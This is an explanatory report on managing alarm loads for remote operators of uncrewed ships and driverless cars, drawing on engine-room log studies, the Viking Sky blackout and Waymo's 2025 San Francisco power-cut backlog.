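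An open door can cause harm in two ways, and each needs its own record. First, a cyclist could hit the door within seconds, long before an operator could act, so the car has to choose a safe stopping place and turn on its hazard lights by itself. Second, the car cannot drive away with the door open, so it may block the lane. If it can do so for 20 minutes before causing real disruption, and a field worker needs 15 minutes to reach it, the operator has five minutes to send one. Detection and transmission take two seconds, waiting takes 30, orientation takes 15 and dispatch takes a minute, so the alarm passes with over three minutes to spare. A spoken reminder to the passenger during the first 30 seconds might prevent many of these alarms.

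### Response times proposed for merchant ships

In *Design and Challenges of an Autonomous Ship Alarm Monitoring System*, Bouanani, Sandabad and colleagues (2025) studied alarms aboard several types of merchant ship. They examined alarm systems, engine logbooks and electrical drawings, interviewed engineers, and rated each alarm's criticality and response time. They then designed a scheme for monitoring 12 identical bulk carriers from shore. Each third engineer would cover four ships, each second engineer six, and a chief engineer all 12.

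The scheme allows 45 minutes for a low-risk alarm, 30 for a medium-risk one and 10 for a high-risk one. If the third engineer is too busy to meet the deadline, the software passes the alarm to a second engineer and then, if necessary, to the chief. In one scenario, four ships each send an alarm within about 17 minutes. Delays turn the two medium-risk alarms into high-risk ones, and three engineers end up working on the four ships. The chief and one of the two second engineers are then less available to the other eight ships.

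The timing test shows why deadlines set by risk level can be wrong. A severe consequence may arrive in 90 seconds or in several hours. If the scheme rated the oil-pressure alarm above as high-risk, it would allow ten minutes for a response, and the engine would be damaged before then. Each alarm needs its own allowable response time, based on how quickly the machine would be damaged.

The scheme also gives alarms of unknown type only three minutes, and engineers handle the alarm with the earliest deadline first. They would therefore handle an alarm that nobody has reviewed before a known high-risk one that arrived at the same moment. They would also handle a low-risk alarm that had already waited 40 minutes before a new high-risk one, since the low-risk alarm would have five minutes left and the new one ten. This order works well when one person can meet every deadline, but when that is impossible,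 engineers can miss the deadline for the most serious alarm because they are handling a trivial one.

Bouanani and colleagues do not say how many ships they visited, and they did not test the scheme. Their scenarios assume reliable communications and end with every problem solved. The study is a useful example of how to organise escalation from one engineer to another, but it does not show that one engineer can handle four ships.

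### Documented reductions

Reviews have cut alarm numbers considerably, though sites measure the reduction in different ways. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) describes a case from Bransby and Jenkinson's survey in which a petrochemical plant averaged one alarm a minute. The company removed 25% of the alarms and changed another 15%. The average rate fell by 26%, and the number of alarms permanently on fell from 30 to eight. Operators would still have received about 44 alarms an hour, nearly four times the outer limit of 12.

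Nine alarms had caused 85% of the alarm activity at that plant. Removing hundreds of others that rarely sounded would have made the alarm list shorter but hardly reduced the operators' load. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests testing proposed changes before making them, by applying them to the past month's or year's alarms and counting how many would have remained.

The Solvay review reduced the alarm load by 84%. Active alarms had filled three or four pages of the operators' summary screen, and afterwards only 10 to 12 were active at a time. The plant had left its alarm horn disabled since commissioning because of the nuisance alarms, and equipment sometimes shut down without anyone noticing. After the review, staff turned the horn on. Scofield and colleagues, who work for Solvay, do not give the alarm rate before or after the review, so it is unclear whether the plant met the usual target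 of six an hour.

Schliemann-Haug and colleagues also cite a comparison of two pairs of similar manufacturing units at one site. The newer units had about 40% more sensors and other control points but had been through a full alarm review. They averaged about one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, while the older units had rates up to seven times as high and two to three times as many bursts. Newer equipment may explain part of the difference. Emerson cites a finding by the Abnormal Situation Management Consortium that peak alarm rates are not closely related to how thoroughly a plant has rationalised its alarms. A centre therefore can't rely on a review to prevent alarm floods.

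Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload* reports that a cruise-ship project cut alarms by almost 50% over six months, but figures from Schliemann-Haug and colleagues suggest that this was an estimate. They credit the project with removing 101,925 alarms and then another 121,600, both calculated from past records. The total is almost exactly the number of alarms that the ten most frequent sources had produced in six months, so they seem to have assumed that all ten would stay silent after the repairs. Measuring the reduction would require counting alarms in the months that followed.

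### How reviews fail

Until the 1970s, an alarm took up space on a control panel, so engineers had to justify each one. IChemE's *Alarm management practical guide* (2021) points out that in modern systems they can add an alarm with a click, at almost no cost. Operators then have to deal with the extra alarms. Processing Magazine's *From alarm floods to actionable alerts* describes alarms that engineers configure "just in case", without deciding what the operator should do in response.

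Fear of liability makes such alarms hard to remove. If a reviewer deletes an alarm and an accident follows, people may blame the reviewer, but they are unlikely to blame anyone for keeping an unnecessary alarm. If the alarm stays and the accident still happens, a log showing that it sounded also shifts suspicion to the operator, even if the operator had no time to respond. A company can reduce this pressure by recording why the team rejected each proposed alarm and having a manager approve the list. It should do the same for alarms that the team keeps despite failing the timing test, so that somebody has to explain how the operator is supposed to prevent the harm.

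Priorities also tend to creep upwards. At Solvay, most alarms had the highest priority by default. Guy Hills, in his dissertation on alarm floods, found that the share of high-priority alarms averaged five to six times the recommended limit. The Energy Institute gives typical shares of 25% low, 40% medium and 35% high priority. It lists the same shares for four groups of industries, so they probably come from one pooled estimate.

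Giving too many alarms high priority delays the urgent ones. In the fleet of six ships, if the high-priority share rose from 5% to 35%, the chance that a high-priority alarm has to wait for another would rise from 2.5% to 17.5%. IChemE Safety Centre recommends a fuller review when the shares are far from the target, because lowering a few priorities one at a time can make the system less consistent.

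Schliemann-Haug and colleagues write that the shipping industry has sometimes responded to accidents by adding alarms as a precaution, without considering the total burden. Additions that look harmless individually can add up. Suppose an investigation leads to five new alarms, each of which sounds once a week on each ship. An operator with six ships gets about four more alarms a day, or 3% of the daily target. After ten such investigations, the new alarms take up 30% of the target. A company that adds an alarm after an accident should put it through the same timing test as any other alarm and fit it within the operator's limit.

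A software update can make an alarm review out of date even if it adds no alarms. A new version may change how often a robotaxi asks for help, how long a ship can hold its position, or which faults the machine handles by itself. Processing Magazine recommends reviewing the associated alarms whenever a process or system changes. For a fleet, developers should list every alert, automatic action and fallback state that a new version affects, and reviewers should repeat the timing test for each. If some ships receive the update weeks before others, the same alarm may call for different actions on different ships, so the operator needs to know which version each ship is running.

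## Counting alarms from logs and fixing the worst ones

Reviewers can decide an alarm's purpose in advance, but they can only guess how often it will sound until the machines are in service. After that, the control system's event log shows how often it actually sounds. On many ships, a few alarms account for much of the total, and some of those come from faults that an engineer can repair within days.

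### From event log to alarm count

An event log records each change in an alarm's state. In *Human-Machine Interface Evaluation in Engine Supervisory Control through Alarm Performance Assessment*, Nizar, Miwa and Uchida (2022) analysed three months of records from an ocean-going ship. Each record gives the time, the alarm's number and description, the sensor reading, and whether the alarm started or cleared. They gave every threshold its own tag, because one sensor can have both a high and a low alarm.

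The first difficulty may be getting the log. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues could not extract it on some ships, in some cases because nobody aboard had access rights to the database. On other ships, the log held so many records that a query crashed the server, and engineers had to copy it in short sections. A remote operations centre can avoid these problems by requiring a complete log export in the purchase contract.

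The number of records is much larger than the number of alarms an operator hears. The table shows an invented stretch of log for an operator with two ships.

| Time | Ship | Alarm | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:05 | A | Cooling water, high | Starts, sounds |
| 10:00:05 | A | Cooling water, high | Starts (second copy) |
| 10:00:09 | A | Cooling water, high | Clears |
| 10:00:21 | A | Cooling water, high | Starts, sounds |
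| 10:00:25 | A | Cooling water, high | Clears |
| 10:00:40 | A | Cooling water, high | Starts, sounds; operator silences it |
| 10:00:44 | A | Cooling water, high | Clears |
| 10:00:58 | A | Cooling water, high | Starts, no sound |
| 10:03:10 | B | Bilge level, high | Starts, sounds |

One of the nine records is a copy, which can appear when a ship resends stored messages after losing its connection. Three others only show that the alarm cleared. That leaves five alarms, and the operator heard four of them. The number heard measures the operator's load, but all five help an engineer find the fault. The analyst should delete a record as a copy only if its ship, tag, state and time all match those of another record, because an alarm that repeats quickly leaves real records that look like copies.

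The analyst then assigns each sounded alarm to the operator who received it and counts each operator's alarms in fixed intervals, usually of ten minutes. The count uses the time the alarm reached the operator's desk. If a ship loses contact for an hour and then sends 20 stored alarms at once, the ship's timestamps are spread over the hour, but the operator gets all 20 together. Fixed intervals can split a burst. Eight alarms just before 10:10 and eight just after it look like two acceptable intervals, so a ten-minute window that moves forward one minute at a time is better for finding the worst peak.

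IEC 62682 recommends using at least 30 days of data and analysing different kinds of operation separately. For a ship, Schliemann-Haug and colleagues suggest separating manoeuvring, sailing and cargo handling, because long quiet passages can lower the average and hide periods with too many alarms. In their example, a vehicle carrier was in an alarm flood only 0.42% of the time, well within the usual 1% target, but its engineers still had 218 floods, one of them an hour long. Since a flood lasts at least ten minutes, the log must cover about a year or more, so there were up to about four floods a week.

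### Finding the alarms to fix

The analyst sorts the tags by number of alarms to see where to start, then checks the most frequent alarms for those that chatter, clear almost at once, or stay on for days.

A chattering alarm starts and clears repeatedly within a short time. The usual rule of thumb is three or more alarms from one tag within a minute. Nizar and colleagues use an index based on the gaps between successive starts of the same alarm:

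chattering index = Σ (share of gaps that last r seconds ÷ r), for r from 1 to 600.

An alarm that starts every 20 seconds has an index of 0.05, the paper's cutoff for chattering. The cooling-water alarm in the table has gaps of 16, 19 and 18 seconds and an index of 0.057, so it counts as chattering. On the real ship, three of the 20 most frequent alarms were over the cutoff. The index doesn't account for the total number of alarms. An alarm that repeated once in three months, after one second, would get an index of 1, so the index is useful only for alarms that are already among the most frequent.

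To find alarms that clear too quickly, the analyst measures how long each alarm lasts and checks whether the operator sent a command before it cleared. An alarm that usually clears within seconds without anyone acting gives the operator nothing to do, but it may still indicate a real problem. The Viking Sky's 18 low-oil alarms each cleared within seconds, and the ship later lost all power.

An alarm that stays on for days has a start record in the log but no clearing record until days later. If it started before the log began, it has no start record either, so the analyst also needs a list of the alarms that were already active at that point. These alarms add little to the hourly count, but they fill the operator's screen and make new alarms harder to find.

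The log can also reveal alarms that duplicate each other. Nizar and colleagues measure the overlap between two alarms by dividing the time both are active by the time at least one is, after shifting one by up to four minutes to allow for a lag. A low-deviation alarm and the shutdown alarm for the same measurement tended to occur close together, so they concluded that the two thresholds were too close and might need adjusting. On an uncrewed ship, such a pair would leave the operator hardly any time to prevent the shutdown.

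### What the logs of 11 ships contained

Lloyd's Register has applied measures like these to over 40 million events from the engine-room systems of 11 ships. The conference paper by Schliemann-Haug and colleagues reports more than 2,000 hours of data, but Lloyd's Register reports just over 2,000 days. Days must be right, because one cruise ship alone supplied 12 months of data, or 8,760 hours. The ships therefore averaged about 20,000 events each per day. Even the busiest ships averaged only about 2,500 alarms a day, so most of the events cannot have been new alarms.

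The table combines two of the results that Schliemann-Haug and colleagues give for each ship.

| Ship | Type | Most alarms in ten minutes | Share from the ten most frequent alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | Passenger and vehicle ferry | 73 | 90% |
| 02 | Cruise ship | 2,976 | 64% |
| 03 | Chemical tanker | 79 | 33% |
| 05 | Passenger and vehicle ferry | 191 | 28% |
| 07 | Vehicle cargo ship | 282 | 17% |
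| 08 | Offshore supply ship | 52 | 36% |
| 09 | Cruise ship | 4,691 | 12% |
| 10 | Passenger and vehicle ferry | 54 | 54% |
| 13 | Product tanker | 21 | 36% |
| 16 | Cruise ship | 2,401 (possibly 240) | 30% |
| 18 | Passenger and vehicle ferry | 408 | 27% |

The peak for ship 16 is printed as 2401, but the last digit is probably a footnote mark, which would make the peak 240. According to the footnote, an alarm buffer was limited. A full buffer can lose records during the busiest minutes, so the true peak may have been higher.

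Every ship exceeded the usual limit of ten alarms in ten minutes, and ship 09 exceeded it by a factor of more than 400. The ten most frequent alarms produced 39% of the load on average, but ship 01 raises that average, and the median is 33%. The two columns measure different problems. Silencing the ten most frequent alarms at their source could remove up to 90% of the load on ship 01 but at most 12% on ship 09, where it might do little about the burst of nearly eight alarms a second.

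Three cruise ships averaged between about 1,850 and 2,500 engine-room alarms a day. According to MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026), fewer than half of the 11 ships stayed below 30 alarms an hour, which is five times the usual target. But two of the ferries met the target for average alarm rate, and on a chemical tanker the researchers heard only three engine-room alarms in eight hours that included a departure and an arrival.

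The researchers also asked officers what causes most of their alarms. Twenty-one named operating conditions such as bad weather and dense traffic, 17 named instrument faults, 12 named communication systems and only eight named equipment breakdowns. About a third of the officers said at least 40% of their alarms repeated one from the previous five minutes.

Ships with unattended engine rooms are the closest of these to uncrewed ships. Their engineers can leave the control room and sleep at night, and an alarm calls them back. Sea trials must show that the machinery can run unattended for four to six hours. In service, between 38% and 84% of periods that long had at least one alarm. Alarms interrupted 91%, 94% and 83% of nights on three of these ships, and 30% and 38% on the other two. The simple average is 67%, while Schliemann-Haug and colleagues give about 63%, perhaps because they pooled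 the nights from all five ships. A remote operator who took over one of the worst three could expect an alarm almost every night.

### Alarms that no longer sound

During one cruise-ship departure, observers noted 42 alarms, and the watchkeeper silenced 34 of them as repeating, irrelevant or illogical. The log for the same period contained 106 alarms. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) gives two explanations for the difference. Some alarms came at the same time as others, so people overlooked them. Others made no sound because the watchkeeper had silenced an earlier alarm from the same source without acknowledging it, and on that system a silenced alarm does not sound again.

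Silencing stops a chattering alarm, and Schliemann-Haug and colleagues saw engineering and navigation officers on several ships do it. But the alarm then stays blocked even if the fault becomes serious, according to The Maritime Executive's *LR* (2026). On a bridge that follows the IMO's rules, by contrast, the sound normally comes back after 30 seconds. A remote centre should log every silenced alarm and limit how long it stays silenced, since the alarms silenced most often are likely to be the ones most in need of repair.

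The practice also means that some of the 2,500 alarms a day may never have sounded. One cruise ship's log averaged 105 alarms an hour, while its engineers estimated 22. Part of that gap could be alarms they had silenced. But people also underestimate, so interviews with operators can't replace a count. During a night passage through the Strait of Gibraltar, researchers on the bridge wrote down 163 alarms by hand, while the two officers on watch guessed 50 to 70.

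All of these ships had crews, and the researchers chose ships with good safety performance. The logs include no container ships or bulk carriers. Cruise ships have equipment that an uncrewed cargo ship would not need. On ship 02, spa pools, water dosing and wastewater treatment produced about 298,000 alarms in 2023. That is roughly 30% of the ship's total, assuming the ten most frequent alarms made up 64% of it. The study shows what alarms a remote centre would receive if it connected to existing engine-room systems without fixing them first, but not how many a ship designed for remote supervision would send.

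### Repairing the cause

One of the researchers spent seven days aboard ship 02 working with its engineers on the ten most frequent alarms. They dealt with six, which had produced about 21% of the alarm load over six months, and the owner later dealt with the other four, which had produced about 27%. The researchers calculated these reductions from past alarms. Even without any of the ten, the ship would have 50 to 60 alarms an hour, more than four times the outer limit for one operator.

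Lloyd's Register found that alarms on a second cruise ship could be reduced by 32% in the first seven days, with further reductions each week. It does not say how it measured these reductions. Because Lloyd's Register also sells advice on alarm management, independent measurements would be preferable.

Alarm counts can also change a lot without any such campaign. In 2023 a low-pressure alarm on one of ship 02's propulsion pods sounded 183,294 times, or about 92,000 times per half-year on average, but in the six months used for the campaign it sounded 22,613 times. The bioreactor alarm fell more steeply, from about 67,000 per half-year to 8,336. The most frequent alarm was now a signal meant to confirm that the ballast-water treatment system was working, which was not on the 2023 list. If engineers repair the sources of this month's most frequent alarms and then compare the counts with next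 month's, some of the improvement would have happened anyway. Comparing the repaired ship with a sister ship over the same months would help show how much of the improvement came from the repairs.

Schliemann-Haug and colleagues attribute nearly all of the ten alarms to poor commissioning and tuning. Topping up a tank fixed one problem, while others took days to investigate. Two tanks in the steam plant kept raising temperature alarms because two valves were mounted incorrectly, which made the automatic controllers push the temperature the wrong way. Changing the temperature limit might have stopped these alarms, but it would not have fixed the valves.

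On an uncrewed ship, a repair like this usually has to wait for port. Until then, the centre can suspend the alarm if another reading covers the same danger. It should set a date for turning the alarm back on and tell each operator who takes over the ship that the alarm is off.

### Deadbands and setpoints

Once the equipment works properly, the designer can adjust the alarm itself. One adjustment is a deadband, which EEMUA defines as having an alarm start at one level and clear at a different one. In *OperAItor* (2026), which describes AI agents that run a simulated chemical process, a high alarm starts when the reading reaches the limit L and clears only when the reading falls below L − h, where h is the width of the deadband.

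Suppose cooling water has a high-temperature alarm at 90°C and successive readings are 89.8, 90.1, 89.7, 90.2, 89.9 and 90.1. Without a deadband, the operator gets three alarms. With a deadband of 1.2 degrees, the alarm starts once and stays on until the temperature falls below 88.8°C. The deadband doesn't postpone the first alarm, so it is safer than a delay when time is short.

The deadband has to be wider than the noise in the signal but much narrower than the gap between the alarm limit and normal operation. ISA gives an example of a pressure signal with noise of just under 2% and a gap of 10%. The best of the options was a deadband of 2%, because 1% would let the alarm chatter and 10% would keep it on until the pressure fell below its normal value. exida's *Why should I use an alarm deadband* lists starting points of 5% for flow, 2% for pressure and level, and 1% for temperature, which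 it attributes to EEMUA. Octave's *Taming the wild alarm system* instead gives 5% for level. The higher figure may suit ships better, because liquid in a tank moves as the ship rolls. A deadband based on readings taken in harbour is likely to be too narrow in heavy seas.

If normal operation regularly crosses the limit, the setpoint is wrong, and a deadband only turns a chattering alarm into one that stays on. Moving the setpoint reduces false alarms, but real alarms may then come later or not at all, a trade-off that signal detection theory describes. The designer therefore has to repeat the timing test for the new value.

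The number of alarms on a ship's bridge may depend heavily on settings. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues recorded two cruise ships of the same design on similar overnight voyages in calm weather. The first ship used the company's settings for its radar and electronic chart and had 352 bridge alarms, while the second, whose captain had ordered more relaxed settings, had 105. The settings can't explain the whole difference, because the first ship also left through a long, narrow harbour entrance and met slightly more traffic.

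Crews cannot always fix a troublesome alarm by safely changing a setting. The captain of another large cruise ship complained of an alarm every 10 to 15 seconds during arrivals, whenever the ship's predicted track touched the edge of its planned corridor. The alarm sounded on 12 displays at once. He could not widen the corridor without covering charted dangers, and shortening the prediction from 120 to 90 seconds helped little. The corridor tool could not follow the shape of the channel closely enough, so the software's supplier had to fix it.

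### Delays

An on-delay holds an alarm back until the reading has been beyond its limit for a set time. OPC Foundation's *B.1.5 Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime* gives the example of an electric motor, which briefly draws a large current whenever it starts. This surge is normal, but a sustained high current is a fault. An off-delay keeps an alarm on for a set time after the reading returns to normal. Emerson recommends a long off-delay for a filter that even a few seconds of overheating could damage, because the operator still needs to know about the overheating after the temperature has dropped. An off-delay can also join several brief alarms into one without delaying the first.

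The arithmetic of an on-delay looks very favourable at first. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every ten seconds, and noise puts 5% of readings over the limit although nothing is wrong. If each reading is independent of the others, the chance that any given three in a row are all over the limit is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 0.0125%.

Requiring three readings in a row delays the response to a real fault by two sample intervals, in this case 20 seconds, but cuts false alarms from about 410 a day to one.

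Real readings are seldom independent. A drifting sensor, or a wave that lifts the liquid in a tank, affects several readings in a row. Suppose again that 5% of readings are falsely over the limit, but that after one false reading the next has an 80% chance of being false too. The chance that any given three readings in a row are all false is then 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 3.2%, which is 256 times the chance with independent readings.

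| Readings in a row required | Added delay | False alarms a day, independent readings | False alarms a day, linked readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 410 | 86 |
| 2 | 10 s | 21 | 69 |
| 3 | 20 s | 1 | 55 |

With linked readings, the delay removes 36% of the false alarms instead of 99.75%. To remove more, the delay has to last longer than the disturbance. Taking readings more often would not help, because readings one second apart are even more alike.

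Results from hospitals are closer to the last column. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) reviews a study of 316,688 alarms from trauma patients, in which delaying alarms by two seconds would have removed 25% of them, and by five seconds 49%. In an intensive care unit, a 14-second delay reduced false alarms by 50% and a 19-second delay by 67%. These reductions are worthwhile, but multiplying probabilities would not have predicted them.

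A designer can make the same estimate from a ship's own log. A ten-second delay would have removed every past alarm that cleared in less than ten seconds. The designer then checks which of those alarms were real, and whether the allowable response time for a real fault is long enough to absorb a ten-second delay. The oil-pressure failure in the earlier example allows only 90 seconds for a response, so a 20-second delay would use more than a fifth of that time.

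Stricter rules also miss more real events. *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) tested an automatic monitor on simulated data. With a moderately strict threshold, the monitor raised a false alarm in 90% of runs where nothing had changed. Raising the threshold and requiring more consecutive detections reduced that to 10%. But the strictest rule missed 18 of 40 real changes within the simulated period, while the loosest missed none.

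On the Viking Sky, an alarm delay of perhaps ten seconds could have removed many or all of the 18 oil alarms that morning, along with the only sign that the oil was low. A control system with delays should therefore keep recording the brief threshold crossings it suppresses, and raise an alarm when there are too many. A limit of three crossings an hour across the four generators would have triggered this alarm, because 18 crossings in four hours means at least five in one hour. The 18 separate alarms apparently didn't give the engineers something to investigate, but an alarm about repeated crossings would have done so.

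Because a delay costs response time, Octave advises applying a deadband first and adding a delay only if the alarm still repeats.

### Applying the method to assistance requests

Software can use the same kinds of rules before it alerts anyone. *Identifying Slug Formation in Oil Well Pipelines* (2025) describes a model that detects large plugs of liquid in oil pipelines. It raises an alert only after several detections in a row, typically two to four when readings are five minutes apart. Waiting for three in a row would delay the alert by ten minutes, which may be acceptable for a pipeline but not for a car in traffic. The software can also ignore new detections for a set period after an alert. This prevents repeats but could hide a separate event, as silencing an alarm can.

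A driverless car can likewise wait a few seconds before it asks for help, in case the obstacle moves. Waymo's vehicles resolve most of their requests before an agent answers, so a short delay might remove many of them. Designers could count these requests from the log if it records when the car sent each one, when an agent opened it and when the car no longer needed an answer. A deadband can also keep a car from repeatedly asking for help and cancelling. For example, a car that asks when its confidence in a path falls below 70% could withdraw the request only when confidence is back above 80%.

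The analyst also has to identify duplicates differently. Three requests from one car as it edges past the same lorry are one problem for the operator. When 15 cars each send a request about the same roadworks, the operator has to answer 15 times, but the company needs only one fix. Each record should therefore include the location, the cause, the software and map versions, and the time the operator spent on the request.

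Ranking requests by number alone can put the wrong one first, because handling times vary so much. The figures in this table are invented.

| Cause | Requests a day | Handling time | Operator time a day | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cones at one long-term roadworks | 120 | 20 s | 40 min | Update the map |
| Delivery van mistaken for queuing traffic | 90 | 40 s | 60 min | Change the driving software |
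| Door left open | 30 | 75 s | 38 min | Remind the passenger |
| Emergency scene | 5 | 15 min | 75 min | None quickly; keep trained staff free |

The roadworks produce the most requests, but emergency scenes take the most operator time. The roadworks are still a good place to start, because one map update could remove nearly all of those requests within a day. A better way to recognise delivery vans may take months to develop and needs testing, but it would help in every street.

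Companies should compare request rates per kilometre or per hour in service, since a growing fleet can send more requests in total even if each car sends fewer. They should also compare software versions on the same roads over the same weeks. A change in the mix of requests, like the one Motional reported, does not show whether operators spend less time handling requests.

The worst false fix for frequent assistance requests is to make the car request help less often without improving its driving. If it requested help when its confidence fell below 60% instead of 70%, the number of requests would drop immediately, but the car would decide some doubtful cases by itself and get some of them wrong. Before releasing such a change, developers can replay past requests and compare what the new version would have done with what the operators advised. After release, they should check a sample of the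 situations in which the car no longer requests help, because mistakes there leave no request in the log.

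## Preparing for many alerts at once

A burst of alerts can overwhelm a centre even if it has fixed its most frequent alarms and staffed for its busiest ordinary hour. Staffing calculations are based on alerts arriving independently, but a single event can trigger hundreds. When a ship loses power, every pump and fan that stops may raise its own alarm, and the operator has to find one cause among all the messages. A power cut, storm, network failure or faulty software update can also make many ships or vehicles request help at the same time. There are then too few people to answer all the requests, even if each one is easy to handle.

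### A thousand alarms on the Viking Sky

When the cruise ship Viking Sky lost power in March 2019, about 1,000 alarms registered in its engine control room within ten seconds, according to the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's final report, *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky, Hustadvika, Norway* (2024). An engineer reading one alarm every two seconds would have needed about 33 minutes to read them all. The crew took 39 minutes to get both propulsion motors running again, and by then the ship had drifted to within a ship's length of running aground.

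The generators' oil tanks held too little oil, so as the ship pitched and rolled, the suction pipes drew in air, the oil pressure fell, and the protection systems stopped the engines. Alarms had pointed to this before the blackout. A low-pressure alarm appeared for generator 4 at 13:37, and an alarm for very low oil level appeared for generator 1 at 13:40. The engineer on watch acknowledged both, and both disappeared from the screen within a minute. Generators 4 and 2 stopped at 13:45. The low oil pressure alarms, which showed why they had stopped, appeared about eight seconds after the shutdown alarms, with some 50 others in between.

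The alarm system gave the engineers little help in sorting these messages. Every alarm had the same priority, so a refrigerator door left open looked as urgent as an engine shutdown. The system did not group alarms or suggest responses, and engineers had to look up some of the messages. Two or three full screens of acknowledged alarms were not unusual even in normal operation.

The engineers could have found the cause in the control system's engine diagrams, which marked the low oil level and pressure with red triangles from the first shutdowns onwards. They were mainly using the engine and power diagrams after the blackout, but did not start refilling the tanks until about 14:12, 27 minutes after the first shutdowns. NSIA concludes that the alarm system made the search harder but does not fully explain the delay. The engineers may have concentrated on restarting the engines rather than on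 why they had stopped, and they had never practised recovering from a blackout without a standby generator.

The final report also differs from Porathe's account of 18 brief oil alarms that morning. NSIA counts four low-level alarms between 05:02 and 09:04, all on generator 4. No hour had more than two, so the repeat alarm suggested earlier, which requires three crossings in an hour, would not have sounded. To sound, it would have had to count crossings over a whole watch or longer.

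The Maritime Executive reports that Lloyd's Register lists the Viking Sky among three casualties to which alarm fatigue directly contributed. NSIA's evidence points more specifically to engineers who had stopped trusting the level alarms, because the remote readings often disagreed with their manual measurements, and who had no instructions on the correct oil level. They had also lowered the alarm limits over time, probably to reduce the number of alarms. The limit for generator 4 fell from 3.0 cubic metres in July 2017 to below 1.9 by the day of the accident.

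The ship's manager has since added a wall poster with the recovery procedure, at least two drills a year without a standby generator, and a separate screen that shows only alarms related to a blackout. A remote centre could copy the screen cheaply. It helps only in emergencies that the designers anticipated, but a blackout is easy to foresee.

### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then wait for the answer. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual volume and answers slowed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that the spike created a backlog, and that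 delayed answers in some cases added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

The company also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but this number alone does not explain the backlog. If every crossing had needed a half-minute answer, 12 agents could have done the resulting 58 hours of work in five hours. Two months later, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time. Presumably the requests came in sharp peaks, took longer than usual to answer, or competed with requests from cars stuck in traffic. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, which may have slowed communication between the cars and the agents.

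Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told officials that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", but declined to give the number of stalled cars or a timeline, citing trade secrets. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, San Francisco described three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. The city's emergency dispatchers also had long waits, presumably when they tried to reach Waymo. If so, the same burst created both a queue of cars and a queue of people trying to get cars moved.

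Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The cars stopped and requested human input when unsure, as designed. But having them request it at dark traffic signals was also a design choice, which Waymo later changed.

During the outage, Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began updating the whole fleet with information about regional power cuts, so that cars can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. It also promised better emergency procedures and more training for first responders, but did not announce more agents. The update should reduce requests in the next power cut, but it will do little in a surge caused by flooded streets or a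 software fault.

### How quickly a queue grows

A short surge in requests can delay answers long after it ends. In the earlier example, 1,200 vehicles send 600 requests an hour, each taking one minute to answer, and 14 operators can answer 840 an hour. If requests triple to 1,800 an hour, the queue grows by 16 vehicles a minute, and after 30 minutes 480 vehicles are waiting. A vehicle that joins the queue then waits about 34 minutes, compared with an average of under three seconds on a normal day.

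When demand falls back to 600, the operators can answer only 240 requests an hour from the backlog, so they need two hours to clear it. In general,

clearing time = length of surge × (surge rate − capacity) ÷ (capacity − normal rate).

Here each minute of surge takes four minutes to clear. The mean wait over the whole two and a half hours is about 17 minutes.

A real queue might grow more slowly, because vehicles already waiting usually send no new requests. It might also grow faster, because a car waiting in a traffic lane can block others that then ask for help too, and because requests may take longer to handle in an emergency.

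Less than five minutes into the surge, the wait for a new request has already reached five minutes, so the shift supervisor needs an alarm based on how fast the queue is growing. An average over the past hour would rise too late. The table shows what different measures achieve if they take effect ten minutes after the surge begins, when 160 vehicles are waiting.

| Measure | Vehicles waiting after 30 minutes | Time to clear the queue afterwards |
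|---|---|---|
| None | 480 | 2 hours |
| Six more operators | 360 | 36 minutes |
| Shared answers that remove half of the extra requests | 280 | 70 minutes |
| Half the fleet out of service until the queue clears | 180 | 20 minutes |

Together, the three measures would clear the queue after 26 minutes, before the surge had ended.

### Suppression and shelving

A control system can automatically suppress an alarm while the machine's state makes it irrelevant. The Viking Sky's system did not do this for generator 3, whose oil alarms sounded although the generator was out of service for repair. After a blackout on an uncrewed ship, the control system could hide the low-flow alarm of every pump that has lost power, because the operator can do nothing about those pumps until power returns.

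A rule that suppresses alarms can hide the cause of a failure along with its effects. For example, a rule might hide low-oil-pressure alarms on a stopped generator, since a stopped engine may have little or no oil pressure. On the Viking Sky, those alarms arrived eight seconds after the shutdown alarms, so this rule would have hidden the messages that explained the shutdown. Any alarm for a condition that can stop an engine should therefore stay visible, even if it arrives after the engine has stopped.

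If all the suppressed alarms return as soon as power is restored, the operator gets a second flood of alarms. A better design gives each pump time to restart and then sounds an alarm only for those that have not.

Operators can also shelve an alarm themselves, which hides it for a limited time before it comes back automatically. Shelving is useful before a flood of alarms, for example to quiet a sensor known to be faulty before a storm. It is too slow once the flood has begun, since shelving 1,000 alarms at three seconds each would take 50 minutes.

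People naturally shelve the alarms they distrust, but their distrust may be mistaken. The Viking Sky's engineers distrusted the oil-level alarms, which sounded most often in bad weather, and might well have shelved them before the storm. If ignoring an alarm could have severe consequences, shelving it should require a second person's agreement. The ship's manager now requires engineers taking over a watch to find out which alarms are suppressed or inhibited, and a centre supervising six ships would need a list of these alarms for each ship.

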